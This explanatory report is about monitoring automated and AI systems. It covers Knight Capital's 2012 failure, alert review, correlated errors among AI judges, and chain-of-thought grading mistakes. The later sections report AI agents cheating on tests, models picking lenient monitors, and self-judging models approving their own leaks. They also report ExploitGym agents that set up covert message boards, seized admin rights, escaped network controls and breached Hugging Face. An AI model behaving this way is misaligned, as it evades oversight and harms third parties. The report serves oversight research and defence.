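A failure in automated trading shows what can happen when a warning arrives in time but nobody responds. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, sent faulty orders to the market for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

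In late July, Knight installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore sent orders without limit, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

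The first warning had come at 8:01 a.m., when one of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Although the emails were accurate and immediate, Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made. It did not display the limits, raise alerts or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so the employees could not quickly find the cause.

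Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

The SEC points to simple measures that Knight lacked. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and an automatic control could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The bank's comparison of opened accounts with passed identity checks is a similar control. Knight had reviewed its controls to comply with a new rule, but the SEC found that it had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. Knight did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

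Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 failure, it paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### The EU's five-second rule

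*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have monitoring systems that generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event (Article 16). Firms must also have a process for responding as soon as possible, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders.

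A related EU regulation for trading venues explains the limit. It says that, to be effective, alerts should be as close to instant as technology allows, which it takes to mean five seconds at most. The limit is therefore a judgement about trading technology, and other industries don't necessarily need the same one. At the bank, the average time between account openings is longer than five seconds.

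Knight's employees had an hour and a half to read the emails, so a five-second alert would not have been enough to save the firm. A kill function with clear rules for its use would probably have helped more, but Knight would still have held the unwanted shares it had already bought, because cancelling an order cannot undo a completed trade.

### When people review the alerts

Most monitors send doubtful cases to a person. Reviewing the AI judge's 109 daily alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 27 hours, or about three hours for every real violation found.

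If the bank keeps one reviewer on duty around the clock, that person can handle 96 alerts a day, so the queue grows by 13 a day. After a month, about 390 alerts are waiting, and even if the judge detects a violation within seconds, a reviewer won't get to it for about four days. The bank could add a second reviewer or review the most serious alerts first. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help most, because it would leave about 19 alerts a day, which take less than five hours to review.

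The 15 minutes may also be too little time. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer of client onboarding must decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which requires knowledge of banking as well as practice in sorting alerts. They see a warning in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a finding that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

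Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides evidence of how attention declines. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky action, and users approved 97% of the requests. That alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the actions were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

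The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had rejected. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual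 approval for different kinds of work.

People pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of the difference must come from plans that were merely unhelpful. Still, the bank would probably get better decisions by asking an employee to examine a client's whole file once than by asking them to approve every step.

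Too many requests can also lead people to remove a control. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. If the bank's employees could switch off an annoying alert, some probably would, and the monitor should report that as a control failure.

These results cast doubt on the bank's third control, under which an employee approves all 200 high-risk clients a day. At 15 minutes per client, this takes 50 hours. A single employee working an eight-hour shift would have less than two and a half minutes for each client, and most of the clients will be honest.

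A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. A reviewer who sees the AI judge's verdict and a fluent explanation before opening the record may simply agree. The judge's and reviewers' detection rates then multiply, as in two-stage checking. If the judge flags 9 of 10 violations and the reviewers recognise 80% of those, the bank acts on about 7. To limit the bias, the bank could ask reviewers to record their own verdict on a sample of cases before they see the judge's. It could also plant known violations among the alerts and among the cases the judge cleared, much as Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands.

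For some decisions, a classifier may review better than a tired person. But the testers' poor results don't show that careful review is useless, and Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### Authority to stop the agents

A reviewer who recognises a failure also needs the power to stop it. Article 16 of the EU trading regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, assigns real-time monitoring to both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function. The risk function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. At the bank, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of new accounts has a reason to wait for more evidence before halting the agents. The regulation also requires firms to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including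 outside trading hours.

The bank can decide faster if it agrees in advance when to halt the agents. An hour's halt delays about 417 applicants, while an hour without the identity check opens about 417 unchecked accounts. If the bank considers an unchecked account ten times as bad as delaying one applicant by an hour, a halt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 10%. If a rule-based check on reliable logs found several accounts opened without a passed identity check, the chance would be well above 10%, so the software could halt the agents automatically. A single alert from the AI judge would not justify a halt, because only about 8% of its alerts are correct and each usually concerns one case, but a sudden jump in the number of alerts might.

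Knight's engineers made the failure worse by attempting a repair while the router was still trading. The bank should therefore halt the agents first and look for the cause afterwards. It also has to rehearse the halt, because an agent that stops halfway through an application may leave an account open without a record of who approved it. The halt protects only future applicants, so someone has to find and freeze the accounts opened before it.

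## When can one AI system be trusted to check another?

If a bank's AI judge runs on the same language model as the agents it checks, a letter that misleads an agent may also mislead the judge. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats both the monitored system and its monitor. A monitor that is accurate on average can therefore add little protection if it fails in the same cases as the agents.

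### Kinds of independence

A monitor can be independent of the monitored system in several ways, and each protects against different failures:

| What differs | Failures it protects against | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Errors peculiar to one model, including those that arrive with an update | The agents and the judge run on models from different companies. |
| Training data | Gaps and mistakes that two models would learn from the same text | The judge receives extra training on the bank's own labelled cases. |
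| Information | False or missing records | The monitor compares the agents' log with the approval software's log. |
| Permissions | An agent, or a faulty update to it, that changes or disables the monitor | The agents can't edit the monitor's rules, thresholds or logs. |
| Team in charge | A mistaken reading of the rule, or pressure to overlook violations | The compliance department runs the monitor, not the team that built the agents. |

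Having one kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. Models from different companies may be trained on much of the same public text. Two very different models that read the same log will both miss whatever it omits. If the engineers who misunderstood the bank's definition of "high-risk" also write the monitor's rule, the rule will contain their misunderstanding whichever model applies it.

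Whether one AI system can be trusted to check another may depend most on whether the monitor has independent information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of monitors that approve an agent's actions, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitor involved a shared source of evidence. Adding monitors doesn't help if none of them can see the evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that pooling the verdicts of five monitors still detected only 27% and 21% of cases in two experiments where something had indirectly influenced a model's answer.

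*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) adds that a judge without the relevant evidence can cause new defects if software acts on its reports automatically. It recommends checking repairs with an instrument outside the loop. In Marino and Lane's proposed loop of an Inspector and a Mechanic, this would mean a final check by a second inspector whose verdicts the Mechanic never receives.

The monitored system should not choose its own monitor. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose between an AI monitor and human monitors of increasing seniority. Most models chose the AI or the most junior person, and they rarely chose the stricter reviewers. A capable system may also act differently when it knows it is being watched, and training a system on a monitor's signal can make that signal less informative.

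### How a shared blind spot limits a second monitor

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations, and their misses are independent. The second then misses 10% of the violations the first missed, so together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose both monitors are also blind to the same 20% of violations, perhaps because neither model understands a certain language. Each monitor misses all of that 20% and a random tenth of the other 80%:

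| | Random misses only | With a shared blind spot of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% |
| Two monitors | 1% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8% |
| Three monitors | 0.1% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 20.1% |

Out of 1,000 violations, adding a second monitor reduces the number missed from 280 to 208, and adding a third reduces it by only 7 more. No number of similar monitors can bring it below 200.

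Testing each monitor separately would not reveal this. The bank would find that each misses 28%, and if it assumed their misses were independent, it would expect the pair to miss 0.28 × 0.28, or about 8%. The real figure is more than two and a half times as high. To find it, the bank has to run both monitors on the same known violations and count how many both miss.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends the calculation to partial blind spots. Each error has its own probability of getting past a check. The errors that survive the first check are mostly those that were likely to get past it, so each later check faces a harder set than the one before.

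In one of Han's examples, half of a system's answers are wrong, and each check misses 30% of the wrong ones. If five checks were independent, only 0.24% of the answers that passed all of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks' errors, the share is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. This example assumes that checks never reject correct answers. Han shows that if they do, adding more checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable. He tested the theory only on simulated data, so his results show how large the effect could be but don't measure it in real monitors.

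### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the errors of real models overlap, using multiple-choice answers from two public rankings. One ranking has 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other has 349 models and about 12,000. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

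In the ranking of 71 models, when both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random picks among them would match 33% of the time. In the larger ranking, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

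Some of this overlap may have innocent causes. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two models that answer correctly will both be marked wrong for the same answer. But the overlap affects judging whatever its cause. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on questions with known answers. If the bank moved its agents to a new model, it would have to retest the judge, even though the judge had not changed.

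Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity as the share of possible agreement beyond chance:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

In a simplified version of the measure, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it assigned to each option.

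Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models to some 8,700 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because accurate models resemble each other. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

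Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They didn't compare models from the same company, so shared ownership can't explain the trend. If the trend continues, the models best able to judge difficult cases will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as the agents they check.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a correlation ρ among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

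```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

These three judges are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Errors correlated about as strongly between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini judges (0.40), so choosing a different supplier made no clear difference. Because these judges make few errors, a few wrongly labelled pairs could account for part of the overlap in their errors.

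*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. By the same formula, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the votes had been independent. At the bank, even if all nine judges answered "compliant", there would still be a real chance that they were all wrong.

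Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for scoring and found that their errors were correlated too.

The most important overlap is between the monitor and the system it protects. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that several safety monitors mainly flagged requests the model would have refused anyway. A monitor with a 90% detection rate in general testing could therefore detect a much smaller share of the harmful requests the model would answer. The study used single requests in English and, for much of its analysis, one target model, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings. The bank should measure its judge on violations its agents actually commit.

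### Leniency towards a model's own output

The least independent monitor is the agent itself. The bank could save money by asking the agent a question at the end of each application, such as "Did you follow all the rules?" *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on 10 models, with tasks such as writing code and handling confidential email.

The researchers asked each model to rate the same action in different formats. In one, the action was presented in a new conversation as material from the user. In another, the model rated the action just after performing it, either in the same reply or in the next one. For code, the researchers ran the official tests to determine which solutions worked. In a new conversation, models rated a working solution above a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated their own code in the same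 reply, and to 92% when they rated it in the next reply. Ratings rose most for faulty code.

In one setting, hidden instructions had led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times as likely to approve the code when rating it as its own. In some email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of real leaks of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the effect.

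Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation itself. The bank's software can therefore remedy it fairly easily by copying the record into a new conversation and asking for a verdict there, although this costs more because the model has to process the record again.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the bias. When Khullar and colleagues used the same conversational formats with code written by another model, the ratings separated good from faulty code 99% of the time. A bank that tested self-checking on a fixed set of old examples could conclude that it worked well, then find that it worked much less well in live use.

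A new conversation removes this bias but not the errors the model makes in any conversation. It also doesn't stop a model from preferring the style of related models. Dussert cites a study in which AI evaluators favoured job applications written by models from their own family, regardless of quality.

### A stronger relative or a weaker outsider

A monitor's independence has to be weighed against its capability. A stronger model from the agents' own family may detect more violations than a weaker model from another company because it can interpret more of what it reads. A monitor that can't interpret a contract will miss violations in it, even if it was trained independently.

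Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared AI reviewers on 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude and three models from other companies reviewed the work, and Song scored them on a measure that combines detection rate with precision. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a new conversation, GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored between 24% and 27%. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant.

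Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from Claude. The reviews in the mixed pair were also not fully independent. They found 37% and 43% of the errors separately, so together they would have found about 64% if their misses were unrelated.

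The best choice also depended on the material, as Claude did better on code and the outsiders did better on tutorials. These results come from one researcher's experiment with Korean texts. He used a program to identify which errors each review had found and did not check its output by hand. The 56.7% comes from one of the better mixed pairs of runs, and others found as few as 44.7% of the errors.

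Panels of judges show the same tension. On all three of Kohli's language tasks, the best single judge matched or beat the vote of all nine. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. Adding five of the weaker models to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok, which was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

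A simple calculation shows why both sides can be right. Take the monitor that misses 28% of violations, 20 percentage points of them in a blind spot it shares with its relatives. Compare it with a weaker outsider that misses 40%, but at random:

| Arrangement | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| The stronger monitor alone | 28% |
| The weaker outsider alone | 40% |
| The stronger monitor and a relative with the same blind spot | 21% |
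| The stronger monitor and the weaker outsider | 0.28 × 0.4 = 11% |

The stronger model is better as the only monitor, but the outsider is better as a second monitor because it detects 60% of the violations in the blind spot. This advantage shrinks if the outsider misses some of the same violations as the first monitor, as it usually will.

The result also assumes that the bank acts when either monitor raises an alert, rather than requiring a majority vote. Under a majority vote, several monitors that miss the same violation can outvote the one that detects it. But acting on either alert increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags a different 1% of the bank's 10,000 daily cases, the bank gets about 200 false alerts a day instead of 100. Where a violation would do little harm, using one strong monitor may make better use of reviewers' time.

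A rule-based check on the approval software's log is often a better second monitor than another language model. It may detect fewer kinds of violation, but it doesn't share a language model's difficulty in understanding text.

### Monitoring the monitor

A lack of alerts may only mean that the monitor is broken, so the bank has to check the monitor as well. Most of these checks can be much simpler than the monitor itself, which means the bank doesn't need an endless chain of AI judges.

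A seeded test places a known violation in the record to see whether the monitor flags it. At the bank, an invented applicant's passport number could appear in a message to an outside address that the bank secretly owns. The bank has to list the seeded cases in a separate register, so that staff can remove them from the statistics and nobody opens a real account for an invented person.

Seeded tests quickly reveal when a monitor has stopped working. If the AI judge normally detects 90% of violations and the bank plants a test violation every hour, a judge that is working normally has only a 0.1% chance of missing three in a row. Raising an alarm after three consecutive misses would cause about eight false alarms a year and would reveal a failed judge within about three hours.

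Measuring the detection rate takes more cases. A judge that flags 27 out of 30 seeded violations might detect anywhere from about 73% to 98% of similar violations. With 270 out of 300, the range narrows to between 86% and 93%. Even the larger test measures detection only for the kinds of violation the bank has planted. Han argues that the test cases should be the monitored system's own errors, because a judge may do well on invented mistakes and badly on the ones the monitored agents tend to make. The bank could base its seeds on past violations and add new ones regularly.

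When two monitors share a blind spot, using their overlap to estimate the total number of violations gives too low a figure. The method multiplies the numbers the two monitors found and divides by the number they both found, which would give the total if the monitors were independent. In one run of Song's experiment, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of the errors were found by both. The formula gives 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors, but Song had planted 150. Only known violations or an outside check can correct the estimate.

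A **heartbeat signal** is a short message that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A separate program, preferably on different equipment, raises an alarm when the messages stop. If the bank's monitor sends one every minute and the alarm sounds after three are missed, about 21 accounts open between the monitor's failure and the alarm.

A heartbeat is more useful if it includes the number of events the monitor has read. If the account software opened 417 accounts in an hour and the monitor read records of only 300, the monitor has lost part of its coverage. But a heartbeat can't show whether the monitor's verdicts are good. The judge in Zhang and Yang's study that gave nearly every proposal the same score would still have sent normal heartbeats.

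**Version control.** The bank should record every version of the monitor's model, prompt, rules and thresholds, along with who changed them and when. If alerts suddenly fall by half, staff can check whether someone recently raised a threshold and restore the old one. Before any change takes effect, a second person should approve it and the bank should rerun the seeded tests and anchor cases. The bank can also use the records to find the cases that a faulty version judged and have a corrected version judge them again.

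**Human review of unflagged cases.** Seeded tests cover only the violations somebody thought of. To find others, people have to read cases the monitor did not flag. The bank's judge misses about one violation a day among about 9,900 unflagged cases. If employees read 20 of those cases at random each day, which takes five hours at 15 minutes each, they will find a missed violation about once every 500 days.

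They can improve the odds by sampling where violations are more likely. Suppose again that all violations occur in the 500 daily cases with a message to an outside address. About 486 of these remain unflagged, so sampling 20 of them a day would find a missed violation about once every 24 days. They still need a smaller random sample of all cases, because violations may also occur outside those 500.

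Random samples work much better for a large blind spot. If the judge overlooks a type of violation that occurs in 1% of all cases, reviewers who check 20 random cases a day have an 87% chance of encountering one within ten days, though they still have to recognise it.

### Continuous assurance of an AI auditor

These checks produce many results, and somebody has to decide whether the monitor is still fit for use. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built software that makes this decision automatically and applied it to RepoAudit, an AI agent that searches code for bugs. A company can use RepoAudit's findings to decide whether a change may enter its product, so it needs to know whether RepoAudit is still reliable. A supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the model's name, and RepoAudit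 will go on producing findings that look normal.

The design separates three things that change at different times. The policy sets out what must be true before the company may rely on the auditor, and what happens if it isn't. The evidence records what the auditor did, including its findings, running times, costs and which model answered. The program that turns evidence into a verdict stays the same when the policy or the evidence changes.

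The program arranges the requirements as a tree. The claim that the company may rely on the auditor is at the root, objectives and risks form the branches, and individual tests are the leaves. Each test's score is the average of its observations, and each branch's score is a weighted average of the scores below it. As in Dussert's system, a good average can't hide a serious failure, because the verdict also depends on fixed conditions:

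| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Pass | The required evidence is present and meets every threshold. |
| Pass with exceptions | The total is sufficient, but a test that isn't mandatory found a problem. |
| Fail | A mandatory test failed, or a score is below its threshold. |
| Inconclusive | Required evidence is missing, too old, altered or from a different configuration. |

The "inconclusive" verdict is the most useful addition. Evidence counts only if it matches the model, prompt, code collection and other settings now in use. When the model changes, the auditor cannot return "pass" until it has produced new results. The verdict is also "inconclusive" if no answer arrives in time. The policy then determines whether the company blocks the code or lets it through and records an exception.

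Lupo and colleagues ran RepoAudit on a small test program with one type of bug, 40 times with GPT-4o mini and 40 times with GPT-4.1. They stored the results and then changed the conditions. Applying a stricter policy to the same evidence changed the verdict from "pass with exceptions" to "fail". Switching from one model to the other produced a verdict of "inconclusive", as intended.

They also tested whether new verdicts appeared within five seconds, a limit they had set in advance. After a policy change, a single verdict took at most 1.1 milliseconds. Updating 1,000 verdicts took at most 1.62 seconds with one process and about 0.3 seconds with eight. The program is this fast because it only does arithmetic on stored results. The times don't include running RepoAudit or waiting for the language model. The 1,000 cases were copies of one set of evidence, and the test ran on one computer.

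The experiment did not test how many bugs RepoAudit finds, or whether a "pass" predicts that it will find them. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't correct a wrong label in the test data or an unsupported finding. It also can't react to a change of model unless the change appears in the records. If a supplier replaced the model but kept reporting the old name, the old evidence would still appear to match, and the company would need seeded tests to notice the difference.

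Under this design, every update to the bank's AI judge would make the judge's status "inconclusive" until the new version passed its tests. Stopping the agents each time would delay applicants, but letting them continue would leave outgoing messages without a tested judge. For planned updates, the bank can avoid both problems by keeping the old judge in service while it tests the new one. If it discovers an update only after the change has taken effect, it could hold outgoing messages until the new version passes and let the agents continue their other work.

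## What has automated monitoring caught and missed at AI companies?

The clearest published case of a monitor catching a broken control comes from OpenAI. The control was a rule that the graders scoring a model's work during training should not see the model's chain of thought.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding model writes in its reasoning that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. A grader that reads this will probably lower the score. The model can then recover the score by fixing the program, or by deleting the test without mentioning it. If it learns to do the second, a monitor that reads its reasoning no longer detects the cheating.

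OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write on the company's alignment blog that readable reasoning is an important part of its safety strategy, because it means staff don't have to judge a model by its actions and answers alone. In earlier work, OpenAI gave a monitor an agent's reasoning, actions and final output. The monitor flagged all the examples the company published of the agent trying to subvert the tests of its code. During training, the agent also discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all its tasks, and staff fixed the underlying faults after noticing each one.

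### OpenAI's scan of its own training

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that graders had read the chain of thought during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It discovered this by building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training runs.

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. It is unclear whether this is a share of the whole training run or of one part of it.

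OpenAI had two main reasons to believe the harm was small. Letting a grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores. The models' monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from their reasoning, also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. As a further check, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

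Redwood mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. His remaining doubt is about rare but important statements. Suppose the model writes that it wants power for itself in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. That would be 15 attempts in every million (1.5% × 0.1%). Over a long training run, the model could learn to omit such statements without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitorability score would stay the same.

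OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule this out. Two graders with slightly different prompts sometimes disagree even if neither sees the reasoning, perhaps on 3% of attempts by Redwood's guess, so an effect on 1% of attempts could go unnoticed. It could still matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that the run may have processed ten trillion tokens (pieces of words), in which case up to 1.5 billion of them could have been affected.

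OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately trained models on their reasoning. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but points out that a model's willingness to mention bad intentions might change faster. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the error suppressed such statements.

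How convincing this evidence is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company added information to its post to answer Redwood's most important questions, but kept the amount of reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. Redwood writes that the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed OpenAI had been selective with its evidence.

The scan itself required no such trust in anyone's judgement. It checked only whether the grader received the reasoning, which a program can determine for every training task. But following the rule against grading reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest enough for a monitor to rely on. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which may pass on bad habits of reasoning, and that training on a model's answers can also change how it reasons. It considers both effects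 possibly more important than the accidental grading.

### Anthropic's larger error

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical fault that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. The fault also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

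A separate fault had already exposed less than 0.01% of samples from Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Anthropic noticed that fault but did not change its process enough to prevent or find the larger one. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had no clear view on whether to avoid this kind of training and so had no control in place to prevent it.

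Redwood argues that somebody could have found the 8% fault by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. The arithmetic supports this, and also shows where reading a sample stops being enough:

| Share of samples exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include at least one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger fault) | more than 99.9% |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
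| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller fault) | 1% |

Someone would have to read about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.01% of them. A program could easily check that many. Even to spot the 8% fault, a reader would have to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there, and Redwood suspects that Anthropic may not have made this clear to its staff.

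Redwood also suggests a test that doesn't require anyone to read the graders' inputs. A program changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and has the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader can probably see the reasoning. This seeded test checks the control itself, and the bank could use the same idea. If its policy forbids agents from considering an applicant's religion, it could change only the religion in a test application and check whether the risk rating changes.

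Redwood estimates that noticing the fault during the training of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a reasonably reliable check should have taken a couple of person-weeks. The reviewers admit that they are speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but they guess that many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. They also write that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on readable reasoning, so the company may have taken more care with its main safeguards.

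### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Unlike the errors in training, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a visible victim. OpenAI agents broke in while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and was relying on controls meant to keep the agents from reaching the internet or communicating with each other. Both controls failed, and OpenAI had several warnings before the damage spread to another company.

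The agents used an internal store of software packages as a message board. The first message dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed.

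On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded the store and it became unavailable late on 4 July. Staff responded more strongly to an alert the next day. They found an unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions. They restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

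Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

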